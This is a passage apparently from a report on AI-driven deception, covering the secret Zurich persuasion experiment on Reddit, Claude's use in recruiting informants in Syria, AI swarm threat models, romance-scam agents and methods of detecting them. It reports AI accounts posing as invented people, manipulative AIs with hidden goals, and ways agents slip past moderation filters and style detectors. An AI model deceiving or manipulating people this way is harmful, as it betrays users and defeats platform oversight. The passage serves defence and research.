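Missing data is a bigger problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded 583 of these because they were later deleted. If people who kept their original opinion deleted their posts more often, the percentages in the table are too high. If none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the AI comments earned about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts, or just under 7%. The researchers later gave totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, which reposts a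 story by the news site 404 Media. That is just under 8%. These rates are still more than twice the human rate, but much lower than 18%, and the human rate might also change if the researchers counted deleted posts in the same way.

It is also easy to persuade someone enough to win a delta, because the poster has asked for counterarguments and loses nothing by awarding the delta. Nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.

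### Invented lives

Some of the accounts claimed personal experiences that made their arguments harder to challenge. According to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient whom a foreign hospital had treated badly. The human reviewers let all of these comments through.

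*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and checked samples by hand. In 43% of the comments, the writer claimed a social, professional or personal identity. About 65% appealed to personal experience, but only 4% to formal qualifications. Relying on personal experience would suit a deceiver, because readers can ask for a source or a credential but will rarely ask someone to prove a trauma.

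In earlier studies of the forum, most comments by people made no claim to authority, so Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that such heavy use of these claims was characteristic of the hidden accounts. They also found disagreement in 93% of the comments, which is less surprising because the forum's rules require any direct reply to a post to challenge it. They didn't compare AI and human comments from the same discussions, which would be a fairer test.

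The archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so an account almost never returned to the same one. Each account built a public reputation over months but usually met each person only once. The experiment therefore tested whether AI could pass as an ordinary member and win an argument, not whether it could maintain a relationship with people who remember it. An agent posing as a regular in a small forum would have to keep its life story consistent for the same readers for months.

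### What Reddit caught

The researchers said Reddit's automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts. A shadowbanned account can keep posting, but other users don't see its posts. That leaves 13, the number of accounts the moderators listed as still active when they announced the experiment.

A recall of 62% is respectable for a filter that presumably wasn't looking for this experiment, but the 13 surviving accounts were enough to continue the operation. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company knew nothing about the experiment until it was over, so the filters had removed accounts one by one without anyone realizing they were connected. The timing of each ban also matters, because an account banned after its fiftieth comment has already reached most of the people it was going to reach.

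According to the draft, none of the forum's users ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments, though some may have had private doubts. The forum had almost four million members, but they provided much less scrutiny than you might expect, because few would see any one comment and fewer still would look up the account's history.

The researchers disclosed the experiment themselves, writing to the moderators in March 2025, after it had finished. The moderators told the forum on 26 April. A government or company running the same accounts would have had no reason to disclose them.

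### The ethical dispute

The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, and that they could not have run the test if people had known about it. At first the university made a similar argument, telling the moderators that the project "yields important insights" and that its risks were minimal. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

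The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. They also said that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

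In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the same article, the researchers also falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent when they instructed it to guess users' personal details. A model provider that saw only those instructions would have had little reason to intervene.

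OpenAI's offline method avoids the ethical problem, but it tests only how persuasive an argument seems. It can't show whether a forum would notice a hidden AI account or whether Reddit's filters would catch it.

Reddit threatened legal action and banned all the accounts. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. As a result, the persuasion figures come from a short draft that was never peer-reviewed, and outsiders can't check which comments belonged to which condition.

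*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an agent that checked claims in YouTube videos and debated them in the comments, using an account openly labeled as an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they included links or a disclosure that a bot wrote them. Later comments drew some likes and real discussions, but one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The trial was small and had no comparison group, but if a label does make people stop listening, anyone who mainly wants to persuade has a reason to omit it.

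### Recruiting informants in Syria

In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, an operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to find and approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The operator offered to pay some of the targets to report on the units.

The operator first used other software to copy conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then helped turn them into profiles of people who might be easy to recruit because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese security services could threaten.

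Claude then helped plan several days of covert contact. It drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies and advised the operator during the conversations. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. Finally, it formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a hand-over to an intelligence officer who would manage the recruits, similar to the hand-over in the scam compounds.

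A person stayed in charge of the conversations, so this was an assisted operation. Contact lasted a few days, compared with years in the XZ Utils case. Claude replaced a language skill that used to be hard to fake, since the operator didn't speak Arabic and would otherwise have needed someone who did.

Claude declined several requests, including covert interrogation and the large-scale creation of fake personas. Those refusals limited the operation but didn't prevent the recruitment attempt, and they don't seem consistent across cases. In another case from the same report, a customer building a commercial surveillance platform had Claude write posts for personas in Persian, Arabic, English and German, some supporting Iran's government and some opposing it. Anthropic linked that work to more than 255 synthetic accounts. It judged that nobody had yet used them in an operation, and thinks they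 may have been stockpiled for later. Requests for small batches of posts probably look more innocent than a request for hundreds of fake personas.

Anthropic exposed both operations by investigating activity on its own service, then banned the accounts. It doesn't report that anyone in Syria agreed to become an informant, so the case is evidence of what a state-aligned operator attempted but not of how well it worked. Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

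### The argument about swarms

All of these operators had people closely involved. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of malicious AI swarms that would need little human oversight. They define such a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents can operate on several platforms.

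Older networks of fake accounts tend to repeat the same message, which makes them easier to find. Accounts run by a swarm of AI agents could each have their own style and history, join different communities and stay for months. The main worry is that they could create a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they assume those others made up their own minds. If one operator controls many of the accounts, their agreement is no more informative than a single comment, but readers will treat it as independent support.

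The size of the community matters a great deal here. If a share *s* of the genuine members support an opinion, and fake accounts that all support it make up a share *f* of everyone who speaks, the apparent support is

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*.

Suppose that 30% of a forum's genuine members support a proposal. If fake accounts that also support it make up 30% of all active accounts, support appears to be 51%, a majority. That takes 30 fake accounts in a forum with 70 genuine active members and 3,000 in one with 7,000, and each fake account needs an identity and has to get past the platform's filters. In the XZ case, a couple of impatient strangers were apparently enough, because only one person had to believe that the community was unhappy. Small groups that control something valuable may therefore be at more risk than national debates.

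Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass journalists and politicians with abuse that looks spontaneous, and to fill the web with false claims that future AI models will be trained on. They describe these as conditional risks. Their proposed defences include continuous monitoring for coordinated accounts, stronger proof that a user is a real person, and action against the companies that sell fake engagement.

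### How much do these campaigns change?

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the best-known earlier campaign, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that human staff could only write and test so much. AI would remove that limit. But if the main obstacle in 2016 was that the posts didn't reach people whose minds they could change, more and better posts won't necessarily help. A swarm would also have to get its agents into the right communities and persuade people there to listen.

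Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale. They expect people and AI to work together first, with people providing local knowledge and credible accounts while AI provides translation and volume. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, without losing credibility in a survey experiment. This shows propaganda became easier to produce, but not that it changed more minds.

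Their paper concerns Africa, where only 36% of people used the internet in 2025 and radio is the most widely used news source. This limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But those online include journalists, officials and others who shape the national debate, and they may mistake a fabricated consensus for public opinion. A campaign could then affect radio news without persuading many ordinary users.

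Simulations can't show whether these agents change people's beliefs. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs whole influence campaigns and records how each message is supposed to change beliefs, but those beliefs are variables in a program. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which AI agents tried to persuade other AI agents in networks of 18 to 42 members. Opinions usually moved toward the position of a single persuader. When a second persuader argued the opposite, opinions ended up much closer to what the underlying model would have answered without any persuasion. No people took part, but if people behave similarly, a swarm of agents would achieve less in a community where others argue back.

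The Zurich experiment, which involved real people, is the best reason to take the warning seriously. It showed that comments secretly written by AI could win arguments in a busy forum for four months without members suspecting anything. It didn't test false consensus, because the accounts usually commented alone.

Fake accounts can also harm a community without persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may be happy to have their fake accounts discovered, because people then start to doubt everyone else and accuse real users of being bots. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, raised the same concern about r/changemyview after the experiment became public. She asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

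## Detecting the deception from the conversation

Filters that check one message at a time can catch a scammer who threatens someone with arrest or demands gift cards, but individual messages in a long con contain little evidence of deception.

Gressel and colleagues tested three tools that developers use to moderate messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They couldn't ethically send victims' chats to outside companies, so they used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and used tactics from a scammer's playbook, such as flattery, invented hardships and hints of wealth. Three experts on these scams checked a random 40% of the dialogues. For comparison, the researchers also used the model to write tax scams, overpayment scams (in which a scammer pretends to have paid too much and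 asks for the difference) and ordinary chats. If a tool flagged any message, they counted the whole conversation as flagged.

| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the flags on romance-baiting were related to the scam. OpenAI's tool once mislabeled "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. OpenAI's and Google's tools mainly detect abusive language, so they missed the other scams too. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which are full of urgent threats, but missed romance-baiting because the scammer's messages are friendly.

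OpenAI's tool still flagged romance-baiting 47 times as often as ordinary chats, but the length of the conversations may explain the gap. A filter has more chances to make a mistake in a longer conversation. Wrongly flagging about one message in 1,300 would be enough to flag 18.8% of 280-turn dialogues. The tool may also flag flirting and teasing, which are common between honest couples. A fair comparison would need honest courtships of the same length.

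The dialogues were also machine-written and stopped before the scammer asked for money. The test therefore shows that these tools miss trust-building, but not whether they would miss the request for money.

### Adding up weak evidence

A detector that remembers earlier messages can combine signs that mean little on their own. In *AI-in-the-Loop*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) propose giving each message a scam score between 0 and 1 and then combining the scores. Adding them up is the easiest way, but it makes any friendship that lasts long enough look suspicious. A thousand harmless messages that score 0.01 each add up to 10, the same total as ten messages with the maximum score of 1.

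Their alternative is a moving average, which the detector updates after every message:

new average = *φ* × latest score + (1 − *φ*) × old average

The weight *φ* determines how much the latest message counts. The researchers set it to 2 / (*T* + 1), where *T* is the number of messages. That may suit a short chat, but after 1,000 messages *φ* is about 0.002, so even a blatant request for money would barely change the average. The opening message would still count for almost 14% of the average, because the average starts from that message's score. A fixed *φ* of 0.1 would react faster but would give almost no weight to anything more than 50 messages old.

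The researchers add a separate score for the whole conversation, which might make up for this. But their main results cover an AI that takes over the chat and wastes the scammer's time, not how early the detector would notice a romance scam.

Another approach is to look for linguistic drift between different parts of the conversation. Drift can have several causes, which leave different traces: a new person or model may have started writing the messages, the same writer may be steering the conversation somewhere new, or a model may be slipping out of its persona.

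### When someone else takes over the account

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, then posed as her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists could tell that he used them differently in his sentences. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case. A senior operator who takes over a romance-baiting chat has a similar problem, because the victim already knows how the persona writes.

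To look for a change of writer, a detector can count features such as common words and punctuation marks in one block of messages, then compare the counts with those from another block. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two features, with counts *a*₁ and *a*₂ in one block and *b*₁ and *b*₂ in the other, it is

(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) / (√(*a*₁² + *a*₂²) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂²)).

Suppose someone writes "haha" eight times and "lol" twice in one block of messages, then "haha" seven times and "lol" three times in the next. The cosine similarity between the two blocks is 0.99. If a later block has "haha" once and "lol" nine times, its similarity to the first is only 0.35. The drop could mean someone else is writing, or that the person has picked up the habit from their new partner.

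*Detecting Changed-Hands Online Review Accounts* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to find review accounts that spammers bought from their original owners. The program compares blocks of five reviews, using features such as word pairs, function words and punctuation. For each block, it drops features that are inconsistent with the rest, then looks for a point where the similarity suddenly changes. It then takes a vote across the blocks to determine whether the account changed hands, and when.

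The researchers tested the program on equal numbers of genuine accounts and accounts they had made by joining two people's reviews. It caught 73% of the joined accounts on Amazon and 77% on Yelp. Its precision was 78% on Amazon and 86% on Yelp, which implies that it also flagged about 21% and 12% of the genuine accounts. On a dating app, where very few accounts change hands, nearly all the flags would be wrong. Chat messages are also shorter than reviews, and a senior operator has a reason to imitate the previous writer.

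A switch from a person to a model may be easier to find. *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines* (Kumarage, Garland and colleagues, 2023) tested a detection method on sequences of 25 tweets that began with human writing and ended with AI writing. The method looks for sudden changes in features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. It found the exact tweet where the AI took over in 82% of sequences, and came within two tweets in 89%. But the AI tweets came from GPT-2 and similar small models, which are far less capable than today's. The switch could also go the other way in a romance-baiting scam, with an agent building trust and a person then taking over to ask for money.

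The person taking over could ask a model to imitate the earlier messages. Zeng and Nini tested whether such imitations fool authorship verification, which checks whether the same person wrote two sets of texts. They gave GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages and tweets, and had it rewrite someone else's text in each person's style. In one version, the model first wrote a guide to the person's writing habits. The imitations generally failed to fool the six verification methods. Some methods rejected them more reliably than texts by a different human, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary.

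Zeng and Nini call these attempts entry-level. They used only prompts, whereas a crew with thousands of old messages could train a model on them. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) suggests that some models could get past certain verification systems for some authors. It also points out that a text that fails verification may still fool a human reader, which is enough for the scammer if nobody runs a detector.

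The same study found that each model has a recognisable style, so a switch between models could be detectable too. The agent in the seven-day WhatsApp experiment switched from Claude to GPT-4o during outages. Gressel and colleagues don't report whether a style detector would have detected these switches.

If one agent runs the whole scam on one model, there is no hand-over to find. Its writing may vary less than an honest person's, which changes when the person is tired, drunk or in a hurry. A detector that looks only for changes could rate the agent as safer than the honest person and a team of human scammers. Platforms could look for suspiciously steady writing instead, but none of these studies tested that. Human crews can get some of the same protection if the worker and the senior operator paste their replies from the same model.

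### When the conversation turns to money

*When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026), a study of dating scams, describes a fairly consistent pattern in earlier research. The scammer sends frequent, emotional messages, finds reasons why the couple can't meet, and then presents money as the solution. A detector could measure how soon endearments appear, whether one person asks for secrecy or a move to another app, and how much of each week's conversation is about investing. These things also happen in honest relationships, so the detector has to consider their order and speed.

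The best evidence on timing comes from *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025). The researchers built Chatterbox, an AI system that posed as potential victims on Truth Social and Bluesky and waited for scammers to write. Over seven weeks in 2025, it talked to 568 scammer accounts while people supervised its replies. Conversations with at least ten turns lasted about eight days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days.

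In 63% of these conversations, the scammer asked to move to another app. The paper puts the median request at 11 messages in one place and 24 in another, possibly because scammers tended to share a phone number around message 24. Cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts typically appeared only after 70 or more messages, and most conversations ended without either. In one 28-day exchange, the scammer suggested moving to WhatsApp or Telegram on day five, brought up bitcoin after the move, and pushed an unofficial trading app on day 12.

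The social network where they met would therefore have seen only a few friendly messages and a suggestion to talk elsewhere. Spokoyny and colleagues found that the scammers tried to be liked in 96% of conversations but appealed to scarcity or urgency in only 7%, so a detector trained on threatening tax scams would look for pressure that these scammers rarely used.

*PreScam* tests whether a model can predict that a scam is about to reach its final stage, such as a request for payment. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 177,989 reports sent to the Better Business Bureau and used language models to turn the suitable ones into 11,573 step-by-step conversations. After each turn, a detector estimated the risk that the final stage would come next. The table uses AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks risky turns above safer ones, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

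| Detector | AUC | Average warning, in turns before the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Turn number only | 77.6% | 1.76 |
| BERT, a small model trained for the task | 83.4% | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with instructions only | 69.9% | 1.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with instructions only | 63.3% | 2.03 |

The warning times apply when each detector wrongly flags 10% of the earlier turns. A detector that only counted turns got a higher AUC than all four general-purpose models the researchers tried. Newer models might do better. Counting probably worked well because the reconstructed conversations are short, so a late turn is usually close to the end. In a scam with thousands of messages, the message number would be a much weaker predictor of when the request for money is coming.

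It is also hard to say how much time a warning of 1.5 turns gives the victim. A victim's report may condense weeks of chat into a sentence, so one turn could represent anywhere from a minute to a month. Every conversation in the data was a scam, so the test doesn't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag a conversation between an honest couple.

The models were better at predicting what scammers would do than when they would do it. When Sun and colleagues asked them to predict the scammer's later actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named 79% of them. Its score fell to 64% when it had to predict exactly as many actions as remained, so some of the higher score came from making more guesses.

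*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built for the messaging app LINE. It uses GPT-4o to identify which of seven stages a romance scam has reached, then explains its answer and gives advice. The researchers tested it on 152 short texts from Reddit, and it identified the right stage for 100 of them. At the stage where the scammer first asks for money, it was right in only eight of 28 cases.

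That failure is less serious because a user would still have received a warning, as the chatbot labelled the other 20 as a later stage in which the scammer keeps asking for money. However, many of the texts were people's descriptions of a scam, such as a sentence about a grandmother who met a man on Facebook Dating. Liu and colleagues expect the chatbot to do better when it can see a whole conversation, but they didn't test this.

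A bank can also look for signs of a scam when it questions a customer about a suspicious payment. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) trained a system called EARS on about 102,000 scam reports and then on bank conversations. EARS updates its classification of the scam as the customer explains what happened. In 1,115 real customer-service conversations, it picked the correct category out of six broad ones up to 84% of the time. It also did much better than GPT-5.4 at distinguishing between 18 more specific types of scam.

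EARS doesn't need access to the scammer's messages, so it would work even if the scammer and victim used an encrypted app. But it depends on what the customer tells the bank, and a customer who trusts the scammer may say that the payment is for a friend. By the time the customer gives the bank this information, they have already tried to send money.

An agent can make a conversation's turn toward investing harder to detect by spreading it over two months instead of two weeks. The conversation then changes less from one week to the next, and running the agent for the extra weeks costs its operator little. If the agent only builds trust and a person then contacts the victim from another account, the agent's conversation may never turn to money.

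None of these studies tested a detector on real victims' complete message histories from scams that lasted for months. Chatterbox's transcripts would be a better test than victims' summaries, although the "victim" in them is an AI. Spokoyny and colleagues suggest using the transcripts to train detectors that run on people's own devices.

### When a model slips out of character

Human scammers can forget details of their persona, and a model playing one can also drift back towards its usual way of talking. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott from *The Office*, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. A separate model rated how well each answer fitted the character's knowledge and style, and whether it avoided mentioning being an AI. All three ratings fell as the conversations went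 on. The models' answers to personality questions also became more like those they gave without a persona.

Even the longest conversations fitted easily within the amount of text the models could process, so a lack of room doesn't explain why they slipped out of character. They slipped further when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user asked about the character's life. If the same is true of scam agents, the usual conversation in a romance scam, about childhood and favourite films, helps the agent stay in character. Asking a new online boyfriend to plan a trip might reveal more than asking about his family.

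A detector could compare each week's messages with the usual style of popular models. If an account sounds more and more like a helpful assistant, it may be run by a model that is losing its persona. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating long conversations, measures something similar. At set points, it prompts the model with the same questions about its worries, feelings and motives, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far each answer has moved from the first. A dating app can't secretly interrupt a couple with test questions, but the target could ask about the same thing a few weeks apart.

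Model providers could instead look for drift in the model's internal activity, as *The Assistant Axis* did, but only if the operator runs the model on the provider's servers.

Slipping out of character could also interfere with the scam. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models with a persona were at first more willing to answer harmful requests than models without one, but refused more often as the conversation continued. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* adds that a model's tendency to please people may make it drift from characters who behave in socially unexpected ways. A kind and attentive persona may therefore last longer than one that has to press a frightened victim for another deposit.

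Operators can reduce persona drift by reminding the model of its persona, as the WhatsApp agent's program did every morning. None of these studies tried to detect persona drift in a scam. An honest person who starts using a chatbot to improve their messages could produce the same pattern, and a human scammer who writes without one would not.

### Telling AI messages from human ones

A platform could check whether a model wrote the messages instead of looking for drift. This is difficult when the texts are short. In experiments by Kumarage and colleagues, a standard detector correctly classified 81% of single tweets as human- or AI-written. Adding features such as punctuation and sentence length raised this to 88%. With 20 tweets at a time, accuracy rose to 98% without the extra features and 99% with them.

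A long con should therefore give a detector plenty of material, since a scammer may send 20 messages in a morning. But those results come from the same GPT-2-era models as the test for a change of writer, and the detector was trained on examples of their output. They provide little evidence of how well a detector would recognise a recent model that an operator has trained to text like a particular person.

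Even a detector that always recognized AI-written messages couldn't prove fraud, because honest people also use AI to translate messages, correct their spelling or think of something charming to say. It also couldn't distinguish an agent from a compound worker who pastes replies from ChatGPT. One scammer who talked to Chatterbox accidentally sent what looks like an instruction to a model, asking it to "please improve this sentence". A detector could have correctly flagged the improved sentence as AI-written, but an honest person with poor English might have asked for the same help.

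AI-text detection may be more useful when someone has made a specific claim. For example, if a dating app advertises that all its users are real people, an account that sends AI-written messages all day breaks that promise even if it never asks for money. Without such a claim, a platform would need other evidence, such as how the account behaves.

### Warnings on the target's phone

Hossain and colleagues propose a detector that runs on the user's phone, where encryption doesn't hide the messages, and warns the user when the scam score gets too high. The phone also trains the detector on the user's conversations and sends the resulting model changes, but not the messages, to a central server, which combines them with changes from other phones. The system adds random noise to make it harder to work out what anyone wrote.

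This would let a detector learn about new scams without a company collecting users' private messages. However, training it requires knowing which conversations were scams, and a victim may take months to realise that theirs was one. A detector that updates itself from the victim's phone during that time could learn to treat the scammer's messages as normal.

Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT models read transcripts of live phone calls and warned users with 92% accuracy. That is encouraging for calls from fake bank employees, which last minutes. It doesn't show how early the same approach would detect a romance scam, or how often it would mistake a real friendship for a scam.

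The LINE chatbot checks only the messages that users choose to send it. This is much better for privacy, but it helps only people who are already suspicious enough to ask. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* notes that victims often explain away early warning signs.

### An AI observer that advises the target

A warning that explains what the other party is doing may be more persuasive than a general reminder about scams. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second AI that reads a conversation and privately advises the user. The warden can't block messages or see the other AI's hidden reasoning.

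The researchers recruited 120 people, each of whom made four decisions with help from an AI. They chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment fund, and decided which files a coding assistant could access. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees or gaining access to the user's whole home folder. Half of the study included a warden, and the researchers compared it with the half that did not.

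The warden reduced how often people made the choice the manipulative AI was steering them toward, from 65.4% to 30.4%. The rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the strategy task. The 19-point reduction in the hiring task wasn't statistically significant.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest AIs, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated sound advice about average returns as manipulation. Its caution did less harm in the file task, where people often offered to share only the files the assistant needed, which is sensible even when the assistant is honest.

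The manipulative AI ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. In separate simulations, where AIs also played the users, wardens much less capable than the manipulator still reduced its success by an average of 21 points. This is promising for phones, which may only have room for a small model.

But each conversation lasted only 9 to 11 turns, and the participants knew they were talking to an AI they had just met, so they had no relationship to protect. A person who has spent two months planning a future with someone may resent a program's warning that their partner is a fraud, and may tell the partner about it. The scammer could then explain the warning away, or suggest moving to an app the warden can't monitor.

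False alarms would also add up over that time. If two honest people exchange 1,500 messages in a month and a warden wrongly objects to 1% of them, they would get 15 warnings. In a conversation with a scammer, the victim may have learned to dismiss such warnings before the scammer first asks for money.

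## Detecting it from account behaviour and links between accounts

The operator of an encrypted messenger can't read the chats, but can still see when each account signed up, which device it runs on and how many strangers it writes to. A dating app has the same data, even if it sees only the first ten messages between two users. A deceiver can write whatever the target wants to hear, but has to send it from an account, and usually needs more than one.

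### A classifier for dating profiles

In *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud*, Suarez-Tangil, Edwards and colleagues (2019) built what they describe as the first automatic detector of romance scammers. They collected 14,720 ordinary profiles from a small dating site and about 3,500 that its moderators had identified as scams. Men and women in the ordinary profiles both averaged around 40, while the men in the scam profiles averaged about 50 and the women about 30. Half of the men in the scam profiles claimed to be soldiers or engineers. Scammers also claimed to be widowed more often than ordinary users did, and wrote self-descriptions that were about twice as long and more emotional.

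The system uses three classifiers to sort profiles into real and fake. One uses details such as age, occupation and location, one uses what the photos show, and one uses pairs of words in the description. The researchers combined the three results either by majority vote or with weights learned by another program. The table gives results for profiles that were new to the system, excluding near-duplicates. About one in five of these were scams, so the last two columns apply the same error rates to sites where scams are rarer.

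| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 scam in 100 | Precision at 1 scam in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 90% | 1.1% | 95% | 44% | 7% |
| Majority vote | 77% | 0.5% | 97% | 61% | 14% |

If 1 profile in 1,000 were a scam, about six out of every seven profiles flagged by even the majority vote would belong to real people. The flags could still help moderators decide which profiles to check first, but a site couldn't ban people on this evidence. Some innocent users are also more likely to be flagged than others. In the full test, both rules mistook the same two real people for scammers. One was widowed and the other was mixed-race, and they said they lived in Texas and near London, where many scammers claim to live.

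The labels came from the site's moderators, so a scammer who fooled them would count as an ordinary user, and the true recall may be lower than 90%. The moderators relied heavily on information that the classifiers didn't have. They noted that the internet address contradicted the stated location for 87% of scam profiles, and that 62% used a proxy, a server that hides where a connection comes from. They recognised a known scammer's picture in 40%, and 22% had sent messages to many users at once.

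Parts of the system are out of date. Some of the word pairs that best identified scammers were signs of weak English, such as "by name", which a language model would correct. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues expected scammers to respond by copying real people's profiles from other sites, but scammers can now generate new ones. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on romance fraud, describes a tool that checks whether a profile photo shows a celebrity or appears on another website. A newly generated face would pass both checks. According to the *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, scammers already use AI to give fake accounts coherent life stories, photos and videos.

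### Machines, scammers and unusual users

Behaviour is harder to fake than a profile, but the same behaviour can have several explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanations | Would a patient agent show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connects from a different country than the one in the profile | Travel, migration, privacy software | Only if its operator doesn't hide the connection |
| Writes to many strangers | Normal on a dating app | Only if it needs many targets quickly |
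| Replies instantly at any hour | Insomnia, boredom, a business account | No, if its program adds delays and quiet hours |
| Is active at odd hours for its stated location | Shift work, living abroad | No, it can keep any hours |
| Soon asks to move to another app | Common among honest couples | Probably, but it can wait |
| Sends friend requests that people decline | Being new or unpopular | Yes, unless its persona appeals to the people it contacts |
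| Suddenly appears on a new device | A new phone | Perhaps, when a person takes over |

Instant replies at all hours are the clearest sign of a machine, but an agent can easily avoid them, as the one in the seven-day WhatsApp experiment did. Human crews may find it harder to keep normal hours. A worker in Myanmar who plays a woman in California has to work through the night or leave the account silent for much of the day there. Replacing that worker with an agent would make the account look more normal.

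A request to switch apps suggests a scam, whether or not an AI runs the account, but it is weak evidence by itself. In the Chatterbox study, 63% of scammers asked the AI "victim" to switch apps. If 30% of honest couples also did this (an invented figure), a request would multiply the odds of a scam by 63/30, or 2.1, raising a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 480.

Other people's reactions can provide better evidence. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes Facebook's SybilEdge, which assesses a new account by whom it sends friend requests to and how they respond, because people respond differently to fakes than to real users. It achieved an AUC above 90% (guessing would give 50%) on accounts that had sent only a few requests, so sending them slowly offers a fake little protection. A fake that waits for people to contact it would be harder to catch this way.

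Facebook is also testing alerts that warn users about friend requests from suspicious accounts, such as those with few mutual friends or a profile in another country, according to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). Many honest people have accounts like this, but an alert does them little harm.

A platform can't judge a dormant account by its behaviour. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the removal of about 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan and nearly all dormant. Meta thinks someone was storing them until they looked old enough to be trusted. A program had apparently generated their Hindi names, some of which were impossible to pronounce. A language model could choose better names, but Meta also found that the accounts had signed up in bursts and had other unusual features at registration.

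A deceiver can also buy an account that already has a history. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, with a combined price of more than $64 million. The average is about $1,700 per account, though a few accounts with large followings may make up much of the total. An account's age is therefore weak evidence that its current user is honest.

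*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that published tests of bot detectors often inflate scores because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. A random user may hardly post, so a detector can do well just by flagging busy accounts. The paper recommends comparing bots with innocent people who post as often, and testing detectors on later data and other platforms. For romance scams, a fair test would include honest people who write to dozens of strangers a week.

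### Linking accounts to each other

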